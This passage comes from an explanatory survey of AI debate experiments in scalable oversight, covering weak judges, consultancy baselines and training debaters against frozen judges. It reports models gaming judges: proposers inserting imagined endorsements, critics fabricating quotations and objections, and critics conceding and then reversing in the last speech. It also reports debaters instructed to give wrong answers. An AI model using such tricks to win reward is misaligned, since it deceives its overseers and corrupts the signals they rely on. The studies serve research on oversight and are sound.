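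On two of the programming pairings, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

Debate's gain over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, which cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable for that pairing. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler instructions, so the two gains on the puzzles might also depend on the wording. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format, and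 debate still did not help it.

These results also reversed an earlier finding by two of the researchers. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Their debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and in half the comparisons two debaters each defended a solution of their own. In one of those comparisons, which used programming problems, the judge accepted 90 per cent of wrong solutions after debate and 39 per cent after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that when two confident debaters were both wrong, the judge assumed one of them was right.

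Elasky and colleagues later blamed much of the rise in false acceptances on errors in the programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. One task asked for a series with one entry for each day from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the automated test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so the approvals counted as mistakes. Benchmark errors cannot explain all of the February results, because debate beat consultancy in only one of the eight comparisons on the puzzles, which have exact answers. The weaker models and the different format may explain the rest.

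### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic has an advantage the judge can use. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than take them on trust and summarise them.

They measured the second part by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and record whether each judge had checked anything itself. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so. The other columns give macro-F1 scores. The critic's scores are derived from the reported shares of right and wrong stances.

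| Debater and judge | Critic | Judge, solution only | Judge, solution and first critique | Judge checked: consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 88 → 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 67 → 53 |

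In the first three rows, the critic did much better than the judge, and the judge nearly matched the critic after reading its critique. In the last two rows, the critic could add little or nothing, and the judge also checked less when a critic was present.

The process worked on one programming problem, which asked for a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, with a given total. The total is found by counting the nodes at or below each node and adding up the counts. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's program accepted totals below the minimum. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge checked that the examples in the problem statement worked and approved the program. When a critic argued that the lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the limit, tried an input that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

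The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. The correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic named this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. It approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

The first part of the condition follows almost directly from arithmetic, since a judge that copied the critic's stance would get the critic's score, and its gain would equal the critic's original lead. It is still useful as an advance check, which needs only a small set of questions with known answers. The second part is harder to establish because both parts held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis, and they based it on the same five pairings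 it explains. The puzzle pairings also used stronger models on harder problems than the programming pairings did.

There is also some doubt about whether the successful judges checked the critic's claims. No person reviewed Claude Opus's classifications. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026) that the critic's superior skill probably accounted for much of debate's performance and that the judges were likely "just rubber stamping". If so, the judges' verdicts were only as trustworthy as the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, so the drop does not prove that the judge was copying the critic.

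### Rebuttals and mistaken checks

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique. For the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but its macro-F1 did not improve.

Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a cheaper procedure for untrained models: one solution, one independent critique and a verdict. For the Opus pairing, this cost about $0.76 per puzzle beyond the cost of the solution, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. Extra rounds also did not help in Kenton and colleagues' experiments or in several of the experiments with hidden texts. So far, the back-and-forth between debaters has added little to the accuracy of model judges, though debaters trained to exploit each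 other's mistakes might make better use of it.

When a judge is supposed to check the debaters' claims, how well it checks also matters. Elasky and colleagues found a group of cases in which the judge made up a fault and overruled two debaters who were right. In one programming debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The larger Qwen judge, instructed to test the program for itself, said the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above the one it quoted prevented this. The judge also gave two different accounts of what the program would print, both wrong.

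A small experiment in 2026 found that giving judges a limited way to check facts could make them worse at judging. The debaters, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, argued about fictional countries whose descriptions the judge could not read, so the experiment combined hidden evidence with differences in reasoning ability. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement.

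| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge (%) | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge (%) | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 |

Some of these errors began with a misleading answer. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the answer was no, which counted against the honest debater. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its argument. The larger judge made the first kind of error more often, and the smaller judge made the second kind more often.

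When the 70B judge could ask 20 questions, it made no errors in 39 debates. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the errors came from checking only a few claims and giving them too much weight. The misleading answers are partly due to the experiment's design. The second kind of error is more worrying for debate in general, because a dishonest debater could deliberately fill its case with true statements that the judge can easily confirm.

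### Mathematics and a stricter baseline

Elasky and colleagues at first left out mathematics because grading by the final number alone can give a different result from reading the solution carefully. In a pilot debate, a critic accepted a solution without checking its most important step, and both counted as correct because the final number was right. The June update nevertheless added three sets of competition-style problems, after the researchers had corrected many of the answers in one of them. The three mathematics pairings brought the total to eight comparisons.

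| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.3 (not significant) |
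| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. In mathematics, all three judges did worse with consultancy than with only the solution. The researchers read transcripts and found that the proposer's defence often persuaded weaker judges to accept wrong answers.

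The solution-only column is therefore the stricter test, and it is closer to the direct question answering that Kenton and colleagues found hard to beat. By that test, the larger Qwen pairing's gain in mathematics shrinks from about 15 points of macro-F1 to 5, the gpt-oss judge gains nothing, and the smallest judge loses about 5 points. Debate still leads by 15 points or more on the puzzles and for the larger Qwen pairing in programming. The evidence that debate can help a judge that has all the material comes mainly from those three pairings.

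In the comments on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and about 0.40 when it approves nine in ten. Consultancy tends to make judges approve more, so it could score worse than debate even if judges were just as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

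The researchers replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing in programming. Its judge approved 79.0 per cent of solutions after debate and 86.4 per cent after consultancy. A judge approving at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the change in approval rate can explain only about one of the 14 points. They also published the accuracy gains (last column), which are smaller than the macro-F1 gains but significant in the same five comparisons. Accuracy rises less because most solutions are right, and debate mainly helps with the wrong ones.

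### Whether a critic that may agree is an adversary

The same commenter's more basic objection was that a critic that thinks the problem through and then decides whether to agree is not an opponent. To the commenter, the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with another model helping it. The original form of debate is zero-sum, so Bob always has a reason to look for flaws in Alice's answer. The instructions in Elasky and colleagues' experiments instead described a collaborative review in which both models could win.

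The researchers acknowledged that their format, which they chose to match open consultancy, was not adversarial. For future training, they proposed giving the proposer and critic opposing rewards when they disagree and no reward when they agree. They also proposed penalizing both for agreeing on a wrong answer, which is meant to stop the critic from going along with the proposer's mistakes. Without an answer key, though, the judge could apply this penalty only by noticing an error that both stronger models had missed or concealed.

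When the critic is allowed to agree, its disagreement is evidence that the solution is wrong. Critics still objected to correct solutions in 3 to 11 per cent of programming debates. One left out a step when tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A critic that had to disagree every time would presumably raise many more false objections.

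The objection still limits what the results can show. Nobody had rewarded the critics for misleading the judge, and a dishonest critic could have agreed with a wrong solution. If the judges were mostly copying their critics, the experiment shows that a weak judge benefits from a stronger and reasonably honest reviewer, but not that competition between two models keeps either of them honest, which is what Irving and colleagues intended debate to do.

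*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 to 4 per cent worse. Following an agreed chain of steps may be easier for a weak judge than deciding between two sophisticated arguments. But the cooperative format would protect a judge poorly if both consultants were deceptive.

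In all of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debaters and the judge also came from the same model family. Another commenter pointed out that related models might understand each other unusually well or share blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test pairings from different families.

Elasky and colleagues hope to eventually use debate for research planning and experimental design. An early test in a related area, auditing AI safety research, was discouraging. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge.

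## Experiments that optimise debaters against a frozen weaker judge

A judge faces a harder test when debaters train against it. With untrained debaters, the judge has to cope only with the errors and tricks that happen to come up, but training makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including arguments it rewards by mistake. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters on stories hidden from the judge and seen a small gain in accuracy, but their judge was a much stronger model than the debaters. In 2026, several groups optimised debaters against weaker or unreliable judges on tasks with no hidden text.

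### How training finds a judge's mistakes

In each iteration of debate training, the judge reads the critique and then votes on the proposer's solution. If a share *r* of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The training algorithm then compares the rewards of several attempts and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

A frozen judge stays the same while the debaters are optimised. The optimisation doesn't use the correct answer, so the debaters get feedback only from the judge. Reward hacking, also called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge, means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well.

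Suppose a judge accepts any solution that cites an invented theorem, and a model cites one in 1 per cent of its solutions. On a fixed test, this weakness lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But when the model is trained against the judge, every such solution earns full reward, so the model cites invented theorems more and more often.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested optimisation against a judge without an opposing debater. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered primary-school arithmetic problems in a format that left little room for reasoning. The model graded its own answers without seeing reference answers, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Training raised the acceptance rate from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent.

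In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent after. Even when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

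The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy only by as much as there are wrong answers to accept:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap can therefore reach 80 points for a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84 per cent of the time. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was 84 per cent and the gap was about 9 points. So hacking is most dangerous on the hard tasks where people would most want help with oversight.

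Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this judge could solve about 93 per cent of the problems the model had got wrong. A judge that can't solve the problems needs another kind of help, such as a critic with an incentive to find the flaw.

### Best-of-N as a cheaper stand-in for training

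Training two debaters is expensive and involves many settings that can be chosen badly. The research group Arcadia Alignment instead used best-of-N sampling for both the proposer and the critic. It tested each solution against many real critiques, whereas Khan and colleagues had chosen each speech by testing it against a stock reply.

For each problem, the procedure was as follows:

1. The proposer wrote 50 solutions, and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each.
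2. The judge gave a probability that the solution was correct after reading each critique.
3. The researchers valued each solution by the judge's average probability, giving more weight to the critiques that lowered it most.
4. They then favoured the solutions with the highest values and measured how many of those were correct.

The strength of the optimisation depends on how many samples a debater can choose from. If *N* samples are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-*n* selects the one with rank *k* is

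(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10. Researchers can raise *n* for the proposer and the critic separately without generating any new text.

An invented example with three critiques of each solution shows what a critic can add:

| | Judge alone | After each critique | Average | Lowest |
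|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Correct solution | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

A proposer optimised against the judge alone would choose the wrong solution. With an ordinary critic, it would choose the correct solution, which then has the higher average. Choosing the harshest critique widens the margin but doesn't change the proposer's choice.

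Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge, on 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed. The three tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming problems, optimising solutions against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Optimising the critic then made no clear difference on any of the tasks. In a follow-up analysis, the benefit came largely from averaging over many critiques and little from choosing hostile ones.

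A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Extra thinking by the proposer, equal to the amount used in the debate, helped less than the debate on the programming problems and puzzles but more on the proofs.

In one programming problem, a program used a formula to predict how many steps a random walk would take to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique contained a calculation for a network with two arms of length one, which gave 6 and was said to match the formula. The judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. That estimate fell to zero with a stronger critique, which gave the answer for the same network as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong.

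Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the average is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but relied partly on a faulty calculation. A critic trained on such verdicts would learn that a specific counterexample is persuasive, whether or not its numbers are correct.

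Best-of-N optimises each problem separately, so it cannot carry a trick found on one problem over to the others. It therefore could not show what happens after many rounds of such learning. Arcadia Alignment also ran its debaters without hidden reasoning to save money, but their text still cost about $500 per problem. Sampling noise could hide small effects of optimising the critic.

### A proposer that improved while its critic learned to mislead

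Another group trained both the proposer and the critic with reinforcement learning. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In one format, the critic replied once to the solution. In a longer one, the proposer could rebut the critique, and the critic then had the last word. The researchers compared the two formats against a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the true answers.

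The proposer's accuracy rose in every condition. With the Llama judge, the proposers trained through debate ended up more accurate than the proposer trained without a critic and less accurate than the one trained on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the conditions no longer differed clearly. That judge could already tell almost all right solutions from wrong ones at the start, so a critic could help little. The results came from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the baseline's.

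Meanwhile, in the longer format, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. It also learned to say at first that a solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

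The proposer could still learn from such a judge because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125. Correct solutions average 0.075 more than this and wrong ones 0.075 less, so training still favours correct solutions. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all solutions would get the same reward and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

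The researchers blamed the rules more than the models, because under those rules the critic gained only from rejections, had no incentive to be honest and spoke last. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

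### When an unreliable judge slows training down

Judge hacking makes debaters worse than they could be, and a weak judge can also fail to correct a fault that a debater already has. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied the second problem with critics that had learned to accept lies about health.

A fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. Brown and colleagues first trained a Llama critic with 8 billion parameters to defer to this model on health questions, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to catch lies. They kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly by itself. The judge was a simple rule that knew the true answer but penalised deference to a health lie only with probability *c*. The rewards for a health lie were therefore:

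- 1 if the critic disagreed with the lie
- 1 − *c* on average if the critic deferred to it

Telling the truth gave a higher reward at every value of *c* tested, but only by *c*. With *c* = 0.1, a critic that went along with every lie still received an average reward of 0.9.

The critic at first caught 8 per cent of health lies. With a perfect judge, it caught about 74 per cent by the end and was still improving, whereas a critic that had never learned to defer levelled off near 90 per cent. The weaker the judge, the further the first critic lagged behind the second. Two language-model judges produced slightly worse results than rule-based judges that caught the same share of lies. Brown and colleagues suggest that a language model may miss the same kinds of lie every time, and so never penalise the critic for deferring on them.

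Lowering *c* both reduces the average penalty and makes the reward more random, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty mattered more, because randomness alone should mostly slow learning rather than change its final result.

Another experiment trained both sides of a debate, using Qwen models that had learned to answer every question wrongly. Their instructions during training were to keep answering health questions wrongly, which made up about 14 per cent of the total, and to answer the rest normally. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions than on the others, and longer debates slowed it further. This time the choice of judge had little effect.

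The judge usually penalised the debaters when they tried to answer wrongly on purpose, so they were not outwitting it. They also agreed with each other less often on health questions, which is evidence against collusion. Accuracy on health questions recovered slowly because improvement on other subjects no longer carried over to them. When half the training questions were about health, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and other subjects. When the debaters were not instructed to answer wrongly, training only on other subjects improved health answers almost as much as training on health itself. Training can therefore be slow to remove a fault confined to a rare topic, even if the judge catches the fault whenever it appears.

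### Debate training with Gemini models

Kenton and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test so far of whether debate prevents reward hacking by a capable model. They trained all the parameters of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the debaters for most of the training.

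One model learned both roles, with different instructions for each. To train it as a critic, the researchers sampled several critiques of the same solution, so that differences in reward came from the critiques. In the baseline, the same type of model wrote solutions for the judge without a critic. A third condition rewarded final answers that matched the answer key, which gave an approximate ceiling. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out problems in all three conditions.

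They also tracked how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and it rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* right ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

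An invented case shows why reward alone can be misleading. In both rows, 75 of 100 answers are right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| After hacking | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The reward has risen by 16 points although the model is no better at mathematics. Without an answer key, a developer would see only the higher reward.

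The baseline's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Its accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose to a slightly higher level and remained there.

### How much of the gap debate recovered

Kenton and colleagues report the following peak accuracies on held-out problems:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
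| Debate | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 0.7730 |

With the judge alone as the baseline and true answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

On 1,000 problems, the model trained through debate would solve about 21 more than the baseline, and training on true answers would add another 26. Debate therefore recovers 45 per cent of a gap of only about 47 problems. Because the gap is so small, the percentage is sensitive to small errors. If debate's true peak were one percentage point lower, the share recovered would be about 24 per cent.

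The estimate of the ceiling comes from a single training run. The baseline figure combines three runs and the debate figure four, with different word limits or instructions for the critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

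However, comparing peaks favours the baseline, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when the baseline had peaked and would probably train past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate's stability more important than its extra two points.

Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Smaller updates could delay hacking even without a useful critic, so a baseline with the same learning rate would give a cleaner comparison. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the two models also learned to write very different solutions.

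### What the debaters learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's assessment into its own solutions, adding remarks in which an imaginary opponent could find no errors or an imaginary judge declared the argument sound. Such remarks appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all solutions by the time it was 60 per cent complete. The real judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

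In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer correctly said that any selection of the first seven letters could remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets. It then assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch.

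But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or already be finished, which makes *k* + 2 cases. Adding these up over every possible selection of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer followed its answer of 128 with a series of imagined endorsements, and the judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

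The proposer trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally said that a problem was flawed. In one debate, it had to minimise an expression and used the smallest value that one quantity seemed able to take. The critic pointed out that the quantity could never reach this value. After a long and untidy calculation, the judge agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

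The critic's instructions hardly affected what it learned. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, while another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. With either version, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

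Learning to persuade the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much larger when the reward came from true answers than from the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems also made the baseline hack sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. Best-of-N sampling does not capture this kind of transfer.

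The length of training may also explain why two groups disagree about the critic. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was about as useful as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Over a long training run, the proposer may learn to write solutions that a fixed critic and judge both accept. But the two groups used different tasks and models, which could also explain the disagreement.

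Two simpler remedies also failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it judged better, and the model learned to hack the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that were easier to check. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened Flash Lite by turning off its chain-of-thought and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it had to rely more on the debaters.

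With the weakened judge, the baseline hacked faster than before. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer rebut the critique further improved both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

Elasky and colleagues had found that with untrained debaters, later speeches added little to the first critique. The new result suggests that replies can be useful when the debaters have learned to exploit the judge and the judge can't check their claims. The weakened judge needed the replies because it was easy to sway, and the critic facing it often made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters.

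The proposer replied in the same style, with its own capitals and accusations, but the judge then focused more on the mathematical details. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, though they admit the behaviour was not what they had hoped for. Their results are also relevant to whether how fast hacking develops depends on the gap between judge and debaters or on the judge's own ability.

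### Debaters with instructions to mislead

A model might start training with a tendency to deceive. As a mild test of this, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to produce a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, though not always skilfully. One solution included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", which revealed the deception.

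Training largely erased the effect. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, presumably because a correct solution was the easiest way to convince the judge. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than the baseline did.

In a further test with the weakened judge, the critic was told to argue for the wrong verdict every time. Training did not stop it from inventing errors, and the judge continued to believe many of them. Even so, the proposer's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in an ordinary debate with that judge.

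Brown and colleagues had found a more persistent problem when they told debaters to answer wrongly only on health questions. The results probably differ partly because Kenton and colleagues' proposer was told to deceive on every problem, so every batch of training worked against that instruction. Neither experiment tests a model that has learned to deceive for its own reasons, and Kenton and colleagues leave that for later work.

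### Word limits and the critic's advantage

Debate did not work in this experiment until the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, while leaving the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited. They believe judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the debaters are restricted.

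All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and developers would have to find a suitable limit for each new task. Without an answer key, they could still notice a critic winning nearly every debate, but it would be harder to tell whether a milder imbalance was damaging the proposer.

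The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it chooses an attack, whereas the proposer must prepare for any attack. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that this advantage can be useful. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer in deployment and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie, provided the proposer learns to give correct and honest answers. But they say the capitals and empty accusations fell short of this ideal.

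In a separate experiment, the researchers used true answers to reward the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, so its tricks were not simply a sign that it could not recognise errors. When they instead rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. Even a critic that can recognise errors must therefore learn how to convince a weak judge of them, and tricks may be quicker to learn.

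### Why the two training experiments seem to disagree

The experiments with Qwen and Gemini debaters each trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics against a weaker frozen judge. The proposer improved in both, but one group reported that judge hacking increased, while the other reported that debate reduced it.

| | Qwen debaters | Gemini debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
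| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | About a third unsolved at the start |
| Limit on the proposer | 768 tokens for each stretch of text | Hidden reasoning before the solution |
| Limit on the critic's speech | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Proposer's accuracy | Above the baseline | Above the baseline, and stable after its peak |
| Judge's reliability | Fell as the critic learned | Stable for much longer than in the baseline |
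| Main sign of success | More correct solutions | Lasting accuracy and a judge that stays reliable |

Kenton and colleagues point to saturation as a major difference, since the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. They think this led the other group to handicap the model by keeping its reasoning short. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions into the available space rather than from learning harder mathematics. The critic also had a stronger incentive to invent errors because there were few real ones to find.

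The word limits probably matter at least as much. The Qwen critic had room for long denunciations, and in the longer format it also spoke last. The Gemini critic also dominated the debate when it had no word limit. In both experiments, then, an unrestricted critic learned to exploit a weak judge. But the proposer's accuracy kept rising in the Qwen experiment, while it collapsed in the preliminary Gemini runs. The Qwen judge may still have favoured correct solutions enough for the proposer to improve, or the run may have ended before the proposer's accuracy fell.

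The groups also judged success differently. The group that trained the Qwen debaters looked first at whether the proposer's solutions improved, because a user would see only these. They thought a dishonest critic might be acceptable if the solutions kept getting better. Kenton and colleagues also cared mainly about the proposer's solutions, but they defined reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC. By that definition, debate made hacking worse in one experiment and reduced it in the other.

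The type of judging error matters too. The Llama judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, whereas Flash Lite, when judging without a critic, increasingly accepted wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues consider the second error more harmful in training. Both errors lower the MCC. A developer without an answer key would see the proposer's reward fall in the first case and rise in the second, and could easily mistake the rise for progress.

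## Whether weak models judge as people do

In the training experiments with frozen judges, the debaters learned to persuade a language model, which may not respond to arguments as a person would. Matching a person's accuracy would not show that it does, because two judges can each be right on 70 questions out of 100 and be wrong about different ones. Debaters trained against the first judge would then learn to exploit mistakes that the second does not make.

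Few experiments have shown the same debates to people and to models. The largest is the one by Carro and colleagues.

### The same debates, read by people and by models

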